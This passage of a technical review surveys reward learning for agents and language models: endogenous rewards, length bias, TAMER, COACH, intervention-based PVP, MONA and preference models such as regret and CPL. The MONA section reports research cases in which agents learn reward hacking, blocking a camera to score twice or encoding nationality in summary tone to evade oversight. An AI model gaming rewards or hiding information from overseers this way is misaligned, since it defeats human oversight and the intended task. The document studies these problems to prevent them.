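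The score also depends heavily on the prompt. The model agreed with 76.9% of academic preferences when instructed to judge as an academic, but with 32.0% of them when given instructions for literature and art. Li and colleagues see this as an advantage because a user can choose the standard by writing a prompt, but it also means that the model has no single endogenous reward.

Their theory gives little assurance for long answers. They bound the error in the predicted preference by Hε/2 at a temperature of 1, where H is the number of words and ε is the largest error in any word's log-probability. An error in a probability can't exceed 1, so for a 1,000-word answer, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.002. They also assume that the training data come from a near-optimal expert, as the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out. That assumption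 is plausible for selected example answers, but not for text from the open web.

A model may still contain information about a state's value even if its logits don't determine that value. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained small networks called probes to predict from a model's internal activations whether it would solve a problem. The probes needed less than 1% of the activations in a layer. Setting the most predictive 1% in one early layer to zero cut accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%, while zeroing a random 1% had almost no effect. Xu and colleagues call this causal evidence preliminary. They trained the probes by TD learning on answers marked right or wrong, so a reward signal fixed the values, which the logits alone can't do.

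### Length bias and the half-trained reference

Using log-probabilities as a reward favours short answers, because every extra word adds a negative number to the total. Suppose a model gives an empty answer 1% of the time and otherwise chooses evenly among 1,000 good answers of 100 words each. Each good answer has a probability of about 0.1%, so the empty answer is ten times as probable as any of them. An agent that maximizes log-probability will learn to write nothing, although 99% of the model's answers are good. An entropy bonus at a temperature of 1 would prevent this, because an agent that chooses evenly among the 1,000 good answers would get a bonus of ln 1,000 = 6.9, which is larger than the log-probability gap of about 2.3.

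*Beyond Imitation* avoids the problem by subtracting the log-probability under a reference model, which is a checkpoint of the same model from halfway through SFT. The reward for each word is log π_SFT − log π_half, which measures what the second half of training changed. Both log-probabilities become more negative as an answer gets longer, so much of the effect of length cancels. Of the checkpoints tested, one near the middle worked best. An earlier reference made the rewards noisier, and a later one was so similar to the final model that little signal remained.

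The training algorithm, Dense-Path REINFORCE, starts from the SFT model and samples answers. It then changes the probability of each word in proportion to the sum of the rewards from that word to the end of the answer. There is no critic. The reinforcement learning stage uses the same prompts as SFT, which came from 100,000 examples in the Open-Orca dataset. *Beyond Imitation* tested the method on four pretrained models, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of the SFT models. These are the win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, along with three variants of the method:

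| Model | Full method | Whole-answer total for every word | Log-probability plus V terms, no reference | Log-probability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 54.6% | 52.9% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 48.1% |

On two other sets of prompts, the full method won between 57% and 67% of comparisons. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, it gained 0.2 to 0.5 points. It also had higher win rates than SPIN and GSIL, two other methods that learn only from demonstrations. With log-probability alone, the models lost to their SFT versions in 11 of 12 comparisons.

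Some of the differences between the variants are puzzling. Crediting every word with the total for the whole answer adds only the rewards of earlier words, which the current word can't influence, so the expected gradient is the same as for the full method. The V terms don't change the expected gradient either, because they shift the return from each state by an amount that doesn't depend on the next word. *Beyond Imitation* proves this itself. The first two variants should therefore differ only in noise, and so should the last two, yet Mistral's win rates differ by about 11 points within each pair. Length bias is a good reason to expect log-probability alone to fail. But the version with V terms, which is the endogenous reward word by word, has the same bias in theory and still beat SFT, so the effect of noise on training must matter a great deal too.

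*Beyond Imitation* illustrates the word-level rewards with a solution to a pay calculation. Changing a correct 1.2 to 2.2 gave the wrong digit a low reward and left the rewards for most other words nearly unchanged. This is encouraging, but it is one example. The paper's guarantee that a higher learned reward means a higher true reward is weak for long answers. If the learned reward is off by up to 0.01 per word, a 1,000-word answer must gain more than 20 in learned reward for the guarantee to imply any improvement in true reward.

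### Where the improvement comes from

Exact re-optimisation with the same reference and temperature would return the clone unchanged, so the improvements must come from departures from those conditions. For robots, an important departure is that an imperfect copy of the clone practises in new states, which can matter a lot, as results in the windy environment show. The lower temperature, the penalty for leaving the clone and the signal that ends successful episodes also contribute, and Scherer and colleagues' experiments don't separate the effects of these factors.

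For language models, the largest departure is the temperature. Li and colleagues used a KL penalty weight of only 0.01 when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward. The exact optimum for that weight is the original distribution over whole answers raised to the 101st power and rescaled, so an answer that starts out twice as probable as another would end up 2¹⁰¹ times as probable. Training stops long before it reaches that optimum, but it still moves probability toward the answers that were already most likely.

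Such sharpening can improve accuracy without any new information. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and three wrong answers 20% each, always giving its most likely answer raises its accuracy on that problem to 100%, but if the most likely answer is wrong, accuracy falls to zero. The average score of Li and colleagues' model on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, in what they describe as initial results. In one of their examples, the original model's output drifted into nonsense and Python code, whereas the trained model gave a short, clear solution. This is what we would expect from sharpening a model that can usually solve the problem. Li and colleagues also warn that the same process could amplify biases the model learned from its data.

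Li and colleagues offer a different explanation. They prove that after reinforcement learning, the policy's gap to the expert grows at most linearly with the length of the answer, whereas the bound for cloning is quadratic. But these are upper bounds, and a smaller bound doesn't prove that a method performs better. Foster and colleagues' results also show that cloning with the logarithmic loss can avoid quadratic growth. Li and colleagues add that a second round of training would change nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for its own endogenous reward. The re-optimisation argument implies that the first round would also change nothing if it kept the full entropy bonus.

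In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharpening also helps with writing, where there is no single right answer. They used the average log-probability per word as the reward, which removes the direct incentive to write less. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose slightly above SFT on most benchmarks, for example from 83.1 to 84.5 on LongBench-Write, but the text became more formulaic, which they call triviality bias. When a panel of three language models picked out the best sentences in 10,000 texts, these sentences had a slightly lower average reward than ordinary ones (−1.11 compared with −1.08).

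Wang and colleagues' correction adds a log-ratio between the model after and before SFT, and reduces this term for words the SFT model was already confident about. The LongBench-Write score rose to 86.3, but with the corrected log-ratio as the only reward, it fell to 76.2, well below SFT. This seems to contradict *Beyond Imitation*, where a log-ratio alone worked and log-probability alone failed, but the two experiments differ in several ways. Wang and colleagues average over words, so length bias can't ruin the log-probability reward. Their reference is the model before any fine-tuning, which *Beyond Imitation* found to be too early, and their correction removes most of the reward for words the SFT model is confident about. They also include the example answer from the data in each group of answers they compare, so part of the signal still comes directly from demonstrations.

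A reward based on a half-trained reference pushes the policy further in the direction training was taking it, as well as sharpening it. Suppose a model chose left at the fork 60% of the time halfway through SFT and 80% at the end. The log-ratio is ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 for left and ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 for right. Training on this reward with a KL penalty of weight 1 toward the final model raises left to 91%. *Beyond Imitation* uses a weight of only 0.00001, so early stopping and small updates must do more than the penalty to keep the policy from going much further.

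Extrapolation helps if the second half of SFT mostly taught the model to answer well, and hurts if it mostly taught the model quirks of the data. The method beat SFT at every sampling temperature tested, which suggests that the improvement doesn't come only from more confident word choices. The test doesn't rule out sharpening altogether, because lowering the temperature sharpens one word at a time, while reinforcement learning can favour whole answers. Another natural comparison would be training longer on the same demonstrations, which also continues in the direction of SFT but doesn't involve reading values out of the model.

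## Ratings, interventions and approval as value labels

A cloned policy gives reliable values only for behaviour that resembles the demonstrations, but a person watching the agent can judge anything it does, including things no expert would try. She may press a button for "good" or "bad", take the controls when the agent goes wrong, or estimate how useful an action will be later. Each response assigns a number to an action in a state, and the learning algorithm depends on an assumption about what that number measures.

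### Reward, value or advantage

A rating could refer to the step alone, to everything that follows from it, or to how the action compares with the agent's habits. These are the reward, the Q-value and the advantage. For an agent that tosses a coin in the corridor, with γ = 0.9, they are:

| Square and action | Reward | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, go | 0 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Start, wait | 0 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
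| Middle, go | 1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Middle, wait | 0 | 0.82 | −0.09 |

Going and waiting at the start earn the same reward, so a trainer who praises the first "go" isn't reporting the reward. To choose an action using rewards, an agent has to add them up over later steps, but with Q-values or advantages it can take the action with the highest value. If an agent mistook the Q-values in the table for rewards, waiting in the middle square forever would earn 0.82/(1 − 0.9), or about 8.2, while going to the goal would earn 1.

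Human ratings can also reward an agent for moving back and forth instead of reaching the goal. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step toward a goal three steps away and −0.5 for each step back. Walking straight to the goal earns 3, while stepping forward and back for 20 steps earns 10 × 1 − 10 × 0.5 = 5, even though each rating is sensible. If the penalty for a step back equaled the reward for a step forward, the two would cancel, as in potential-based shaping, but nothing ensures that trainers balance their ratings this way. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that earlier studies often found such "positive reward cycles" when agents maximized human feedback as a reward.

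Treating ratings as rewards sometimes works. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which a trainer gave ratings of +0.5 or −0.5 to a program learning to control a prosthetic arm. The program learned useful policies when the ratings were consistent and worse ones when they were inconsistent.

Discounting also reduces the advantage of looping. Stepping back and forth forever still earns more than the direct route when γ = 0.9 (2.89 versus 2.71), but less when γ = 0.8 (1.67 versus 2.44).

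### TAMER predicts the rating

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, took this to the limit of γ = 0. Their method, TAMER, fits a function Ĥ(s,a) to the ratings h by minimizing the squared error over all ratings so far:

Σ_t [Ĥ(s_t,a_t) − h_t]²

In each state, the agent then takes the action with the highest Ĥ(s,a). It never adds up ratings over time, so it has no incentive to follow the praise loop, and it relies on the trainer to consider each action's long-term effects.

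Zhang and colleagues interpret Ĥ as an estimate of the Q-function for the policy the trainer has in mind. The agent will behave well if the best action in each state gets the highest average rating, even if the ratings aren't discounted returns. Good behaviour therefore doesn't prove that Ĥ's values are comparable across states. A trainer may well give the same +1 for a step at the start and a step just before the goal.

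Ratings are hard to match to actions because people react about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. A robot that chooses an action every 33 milliseconds makes about 18 decisions in that window, so TAMER divides each rating among them.

Deep TAMER, a 2018 extension of TAMER, learns to play an Atari bowling game from raw images. Ratings are too scarce to train a large network to process images, so the method first trains part of the network to compress and reconstruct game images. It also stores and reuses old ratings. Zhang and colleagues report that the agents eventually played better than their trainers.

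Knox and Stone later returned to far-sighted learning in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this approach needs a model of the environment and must treat the end of an episode specially. When ratings are mostly positive, an agent gains by never finishing the episode, as it does with CSIL's positive rewards.

### Ratings change with the agent's habits

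TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same rating whatever the agent usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people recruited online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For two episodes, the bad dog walked straight across the green squares, the alright dog took a safe detour and the good dog took the shortest safe route. In the third episode, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the ratings of its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50:

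| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised a step if they had seen worse behavior, and punished the same step in the same place if they had not. Their feedback behaved like an advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average.

The ratings only partly match the advantage, however. A dog that always takes the detour has an advantage of zero for taking it again, but participants punished it. If ratings tracked advantage alone, the good dog's lapse would have earned the lowest rating of all, but its ratings didn't differ significantly from the alright dog's. The ratings look like a mixture of an advantage and a fixed standard, probably because participants also compared each step with the shortest route, which they wanted from the start.

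### COACH puts the rating in place of the advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans), on the advantage reading. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by raising the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, which they normally estimate with a critic. COACH uses the person's rating h instead:

θ ← θ + α h ∇ log π(a|s)

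Here θ is the policy's adjustable weights and α is the learning rate. Suppose the agent starts out equally likely to go or wait, its policy has one adjustable score per action, and α = 1. One rating of +1 for going raises the probability of going to 73%, and a second raises it to 82%. A rating of zero leaves the probability unchanged.

If the ratings equal the advantages, the algorithm converges to a local optimum of the expected return. Ratings equal to the Q-values also work, since the extra V(s) doesn't change the expected update. The trainer would have to know the agent's policy to give exact advantages, but in practice she estimates it by watching the agent.

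TAMER and COACH treat faint praise differently. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay put when it saw a ball, using many rapid rewards, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for staying, it drove off. Ĥ, TAMER's estimate of the trainer's rating, might have been 5 for staying and 4 for driving. A new rating of 1 for staying that moved the estimate halfway would lower it to 3, below the estimate for driving. Under COACH, any positive rating makes staying more likely, so a trainer can praise less as the agent improves.

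For real-time use, COACH keeps a fading record of recent gradients, called an eligibility trace, so that one rating can reinforce a stretch of behaviour. On the robot, ratings of +1 and −1 used a trace that fades by half in about 0.45 seconds, while a rating of +4 used a trace that takes almost four minutes to fade by half. Each training session lasted less than two minutes, so a +4 in effect rewarded nearly everything the robot had done in the run.

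With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours the trainer attempted. In the most elaborate, the trainer taught it to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and gave it +4 when it arrived. The robot then drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed on the two that combined earlier lessons. However, the trainer was a co-author who knew both algorithms and chose strategies suited to COACH, so the comparison shows more about what an expert can do with COACH than about how ordinary users would fare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extends COACH to deep networks and tests it in a 3D game.

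COACH learns no value function, so the trainer's values affect the agent only through changes to its policy. TAMER's Ĥ, by contrast, records which actions the trainer preferred, and another program could inspect or reuse that record.

### Three algorithms under three kinds of feedback

Some trainers may mean neither a value nor an advantage, but simply that an action was right or wrong. *Policy Shaping*, the 2013 paper that introduced the Advise algorithm, takes ratings in this sense. If each label is correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels, then Advise takes the probability that the action is good to be

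C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If each label is correct with probability C = 0.8, an action with two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones has a 94% probability of being right. This score measures confidence that the action is right rather than the action's value, so a slightly wasteful action and a fatal one can get the same score.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, compared algorithms when feedback consists of one-step rewards, advantages, or a 1 for each action that matches the trainer's intended policy and a 0 for any other. They used a variant of COACH called E-COACH, which adds up the gradients of all actions in the episode so far and moves the policy in the direction of that sum, multiplied by the latest rating and by γ^t. Simulated trainers gave the feedback in a 10-by-10 grid world, with 150 episodes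 per run and ten runs for each algorithm:

| Algorithm | One-step reward | Match with intended policy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-COACH | Learned the task | Learned the task | Learned the task |
| Q-learning | Learned the task | Learned the task | Learned the task, without a proof |
| TAMER | Did poorly | Learned the task | Had difficulty |

E-COACH can learn from both rewards and advantages because its sum of gradients credits each action with all the ratings that come later. If these are rewards, their discounted sum is an estimate of the Q-value. If they are advantages, the later ones average to zero under the agent's own policy, which leaves only the action's own advantage. TAMER fails with one-step rewards because it uses only the next rating, and most steps in such a task have the same reward. It is less clear that TAMER fails with advantages. The best action always has the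 highest advantage, so TAMER should succeed if it can track the changing ratings, and Shah and colleagues mention that it did well in MacGlashan's experiments.

They also found a flaw in the original COACH, which ignores the discount factor. In their example, going left gives 4 now and 10 a step later, while going right gives 10 now. Right is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH goes left for any γ.

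The proof for right-or-wrong feedback also has a gap. It compares infinite sums of ratings, so the praise loop can return in a task that ends at the goal. Suppose the agent can also step back from the corridor's middle square to the start, and the trainer gives 1 for moving toward the goal and 0 for anything else. Going straight to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, but moving between the two squares forever earns 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.3. Even so, both E-COACH and Q-learning earned the maximum task reward in the grid-world test.

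Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which some human trainers mostly rewarded, others mostly punished, and the meaning of silence changed with the instructions. An algorithm that treats silence as zero will wrongly score behavior when a trainer stays silent because they are satisfied.

### Interventions as labels for a Q-function

A person who takes over the controls provides more than a bad mark, because she also shows what the agent should have done. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, turn such takeovers into labels for a Q-function. A person watches the agent drive a simulated car and holds down a button to take control. While she drives, the program records her action a_h and the action a_n that the agent would have taken. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) then trains Q to reduce the sum of two losses:

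- Label loss: (Q(s,a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s,a_n) + 1)²
- TD loss: (Q(s,a) − γ max_{a'} Q(s',a'))²

The label loss applies to steps under human control, and the TD loss applies to all steps. The TD loss is the usual one with a reward of zero, so it only spreads the labels to earlier states. If the person's action at a bend has a value of 1 and γ = 0.9, an action that leads to the bend gets 0.9, and the one before it gets 0.81.

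The −1 for an overridden action can't be used as a reward, because TD learning needs to know which state follows an action, and the car never carried that one out. This leaves only the +1 for the person's steps, and an agent that maximizes such rewards does best by driving badly, so that the person keeps taking over. Peng and colleagues found in a preliminary experiment that such an agent learned nothing, however much the person intervened. When the +1 is used as a label instead, the value of the person's action has a target of 1 and doesn't grow with the number of takeovers.

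In PVP, Q measures how soon the agent can do something the person has demonstrated, much as it does with SQIL's made-up rewards, and reaching the destination has no value in itself. Because the TD target uses the best action in the next state, a state where the person took over counts as a good one. An action that brings the car to the bend gets 0.9 whether the approach was careful or reckless, while one that leads to a quiet road ten steps from the nearest takeover gets only 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The agent learns from the negative labels what to avoid at the moment of takeover, but not which earlier mistake made the takeover necessary.

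In practice, the method taught driving quickly. These are results from MetaDrive, a driving simulator with heavy traffic, on roads that the agents hadn't seen in training:

| Method | Training steps | Steps under human control | Success rate | Crashes per test episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 86% | 0.90 |
| PVP without TD loss | 40,500 | 13,500 | 22% | 1.28 |
| Imitation weighted toward interventions | 45,000 | 35,800 | 47% | 1.46 |
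| Behavioural cloning | None | 30,000 | 7% | 2.17 |
| TD3, with the simulator's reward | 1,000,000 | 0 | 70% | 0.47 |
| Human driver | None | 30,000 | 97% | 0.39 |

PVP builds on TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. During training, TD3 crashed about 1,740 times, compared with 77 times for PVP, because TD3 had no human to take over. Once trained, the PVP agent reached its destination more often than the TD3 agent but crashed almost twice as often. One might expect the higher crash rate, since PVP's values don't depend on crashes.

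In CARLA, another driving simulator, PVP succeeded 73% of the time after 24,000 steps, compared with 60% for the weighted imitation method. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, PVP learned a driving task in 16 minutes, with a human in control for 1,200 steps.

Removing the TD loss hurt performance most in MetaDrive, so spreading the labels seems to matter more than the labels alone. The squares in the label loss also matter, because without them the loss would push Q(s,a_h) up and Q(s,a_n) down without limit. When Peng and colleagues tried this in CARLA, success fell to 27%. These comparisons rest on few runs, since each needs a person at the controls, and the researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run.

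PVP also assumes that the person is attentive and always drives well. If she swerves by mistake, PVP still labels the swerve 1. The method cannot help with tasks that people can judge but not perform.

### MONA replaces later rewards with foresight

An overseer who can't perform a task may still be able to judge whether a step is likely to help. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use such judgements for safety rather than speed. Ordinary reinforcement learning can discover plans of several steps that earn a high reward in ways nobody intended, and people may not recognise such a plan when they see it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", prevents the agent from learning from the later rewards that make such plans pay. In each state, the agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

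r(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

where r is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. As in TAMER, the agent looks only one step ahead and a person supplies the foresight. The sum has the form of a Q-value, with the overseer's estimate in place of γE[V(s')].

If r_A equals the expected optimal value of the next state, MONA finds the optimal policy, by the Bellman equation. If r_A equals the value of the next state under the overseer's own policy, the agent does at least as well as the overseer. For example, suppose the overseer tosses a coin in the corridor and knows the resulting values, 0.909 for the middle square and 0.744 for the start. An agent that follows her estimates always goes, so its value at the start is 0.9, whereas copying her coin toss would give 0.744.

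Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in several settings, including a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. It is meant to push in only one of the two boxes, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and get the reward of 1 twice.

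The researchers computed the approval as the value function of a policy that does the task as intended. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward and has a low value under that policy, so a one-step agent has no reason to do it. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera, whereas one trained with MONA learned to push in one box. Even an agent that already blocked the camera at the start of training stopped doing so under MONA, so the effect doesn't depend on the agent failing to discover the trick.

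The optimality theorem holds for any reward used to define the values. If the overseer had computed her values from the flawed reward, which rewards both boxes, the one-step agent would have blocked the camera too. Because the agent looks only one step ahead, its safety depends on the overseer's values being right.

It therefore matters how the overseer makes her estimate. In the most cautious version, she predicts how well she could finish the task herself after the agent's action, which gives the value under her own policy. She can also predict how well the agent would finish it, which allows plans that she understands but couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second version to be the right choice in many cases.

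The problem returns when approval is based on a measured outcome instead of a predicted one. In another experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions. But the model learned to hide nationality again when a frozen copy of it made a decision from each summary and the score of that decision was used as the approval. A measured return is usually a more accurate label for a value function than a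 predicted one, but here it rewarded a plan that the overseer would have rejected.

### When the overseer's foresight is poor

A wrong potential in reward shaping slows learning, but the agent can eventually correct it from later rewards. A MONA agent never optimizes over later rewards, so errors in the approval stay in its behaviour. Suppose the true values in the corridor are 1 for the middle square and 0.9 for the start, and an overseer estimates each with an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. She will rank the start above the middle about 24% of the time, and the agent will then wait at the start forever.

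Random errors had a similar effect in Camera Dropbox, where the one-step agent failed at the task more often when Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval. Letting the agent optimize over several steps restored much of its performance, and up to a certain number of steps it still didn't block the camera. That limit depends on the length of the shortest harmful plan, which nobody would know in a real application. Very noisy approval led to more camera blocking than no approval.

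Consistent errors by the overseer have a different effect. An overseer who can't see why a move is good won't approve it, so the agent won't learn it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. They doubt that MONA could produce such a move, and in 2025 they advised against using the method for the systems of the time. The agent also gains from any single action that merely looks good to the overseer, such as a persuasive but false explanation.

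Exact values are available only in toy problems, so a practical version would have to learn its approval from data. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this after checking the original result against the data that Farquhar's team had released:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
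| MONA with exact approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best new run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath's learned approval is the difference between two classifiers' predictions, one for the probability that the agent will end up behaving as intended and one for the probability that it will cheat. Training the second classifier requires examples that someone has identified as cheating, but MONA is meant to work when nobody can identify cheating.

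The best learned version never cheated, but it also failed to do the task in 88% of cases. An agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat, so its clean record is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might produce an agent that does the task properly or one that blocks the camera.

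## Learning advantages from pairwise preferences

An overseer who can't reliably score an action may still be able to tell which of two attempts is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) also notes that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. But a comparison doesn't include a number, so turning comparisons into values requires a model of how people choose.

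### Two models of what people compare

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each option a score u. The probability that a person prefers option 1 to option 2 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = σ(u₁ − u₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit the model, a program adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible.

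In reinforcement learning, the options are usually segments, which are short stretches of behaviour of equal length. Most researchers take a segment's score to be the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare regret instead, which is how far the actions in a segment fall short of the best ones:

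regret = Σ_t [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t)] = −Σ_t A*(s_t,a_t)

The stars mark values under the optimal policy. A segment's score is the sum of its actions' optimal advantages, which is zero if every action was optimal and negative otherwise.

Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal, each step has a reward of −1, and γ = 1. In one segment it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose between them at random. But the first ends in a state with value −3 and the second in a state with value −7. When transitions are deterministic, regret is the starting value minus the sum of the rewards and the final value. This gives −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first segment and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first 98% of the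 time.

The summed-reward model can also rank the worse segment higher. Knox and colleagues describe one car that is speeding toward a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

The models also differ in how they score lucky outcomes. Buying a winning lottery ticket brings a large reward but is still a bad decision, and the regret model scores it as one because Q* averages over all possible draws.

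The two models agree when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. The starting values then cancel and the final values are zero, which leaves only the rewards. A language model's complete answers to the same prompt satisfy these conditions.

### An experiment with a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited online. Participants first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50 and each move cost a dollar or two. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

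The regret model predicted these choices better than summed reward did, with an average loss on held-out choices of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Guessing gives 0.69. Neither model predicted individual choices well, since these losses correspond to giving the actual choice a typical probability of about 57% and 54%, respectively. Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of about 0.3.

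With about 180 preferences or more, a program learned to drive near-optimally under either model, but with between 18 and 90, it did so more often under the regret model. The researchers had collected some of the pairs to help the summed-reward model, because without those pairs it led to worse driving than random moves.

This is good evidence that people consider where a segment leads, but the van's moves were deterministic, so the study doesn't show how people treat luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are asked. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, which is harder in tasks they don't know well.

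Even a perfectly consistent judge may reveal too little to identify the best policy if she compares summed rewards. For example, a safe action might be worth 0, while a gamble either loses 10 or wins some amount, with equal probability. She ranks a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss whether the win is worth 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. A judge who compares regret would prefer the gamble whenever it is the better decision, even when it loses. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences always identify the optimal policies. Summed-reward preferences can be more informative when people are inconsistent, because how often they choose an option then reflects how much larger its summed reward is.

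### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most programs that learn from preferences still assume summed rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examine the consequences in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. Such a program fits a function g(s,a) to the choices using

P(1 ≻ 2) = σ(Σ g over segment 1 − Σ g over segment 2)

and calls g a reward. If people actually compare regret, the same fitting procedure makes g an estimate of the optimal advantage A*. The program then runs reinforcement learning on g, as if advantages had to be added up over time.

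This does no harm when g equals A* exactly, because A* is the true reward shaped with V*, the ideal potential. The reinforcement learning stage is then unnecessary, since the agent could pick the action with the highest g in each state.

Treating estimated advantages as rewards can make an agent fail at its task if the estimates are off by a constant. Preferences between equally long segments don't determine this constant, because adding it to g changes both totals by the same amount. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the optimal advantages in the middle square are 0 for going and −0.1 for waiting. If both estimates are 0.2 too high, they are 0.2 and 0.1. An agent that treats them as rewards gets 0.2 for going to the goal but 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 for waiting forever, so it never finishes. An agent that picks the action with the highest g still goes to the goal. Estimates that are too low can make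 an agent that treats them as rewards end a task it should continue, such as balancing a pole.

In deterministic tasks without discounting, the direction of this bias depends on loops, which are paths that return to their starting state. If some loop has a positive total reward, the agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating it. If every loop has a negative total, the agent does best by ending the task. Knox and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on g with picking the highest g in 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, using simulated preferences. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the bias from loops correctly predicted which did better in 73 of them.

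One remedy is to let segments continue past the end of the task, with g fixed at zero for the extra steps. A segment that finishes early then has fewer steps that the constant can affect, so the preferences give some information about the constant. This moved the highest g in each state closer to zero, but not all the way there. Subtracting the highest g in each state would remove the error completely, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it could change the optimal policy if people actually compare summed rewards.

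Their analysis also suggests a different interpretation of how companies trained early chat models. The training treated each reply as a complete task and ignored the rest of the conversation, which would be a strange way to use a reward. But if the raters considered where each reply was likely to lead, the learned score was already an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring reply was correct.

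### Contrastive Preference Learning

If preferences reveal advantages, a program can learn a policy from them without reinforcement learning. But not every function is a valid advantage function. With an entropy bonus and no reference policy, the soft-optimal policy is π*(a|s) = exp(A*(s,a)/β), so exp(A*(s,a)/β) must sum to 1 over the actions in each state. A large neural network that outputs advantages can't easily satisfy this condition, especially when actions are continuous.

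Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid the problem by taking logarithms, which gives A*(s,a) = β log π*(a|s). Substituting this into the regret model gives

P(1 ≻ 2) = σ(β Σ_t γ^t log π(a_t|s_t) over segment 1 − the same sum over segment 2)

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) trains a policy to make the recorded choices likely under this formula. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so this leaves no constant undetermined, and the log-probabilities are always the optimal advantages for some reward. With unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, the policy converges to the soft-optimal policy for the person's reward.

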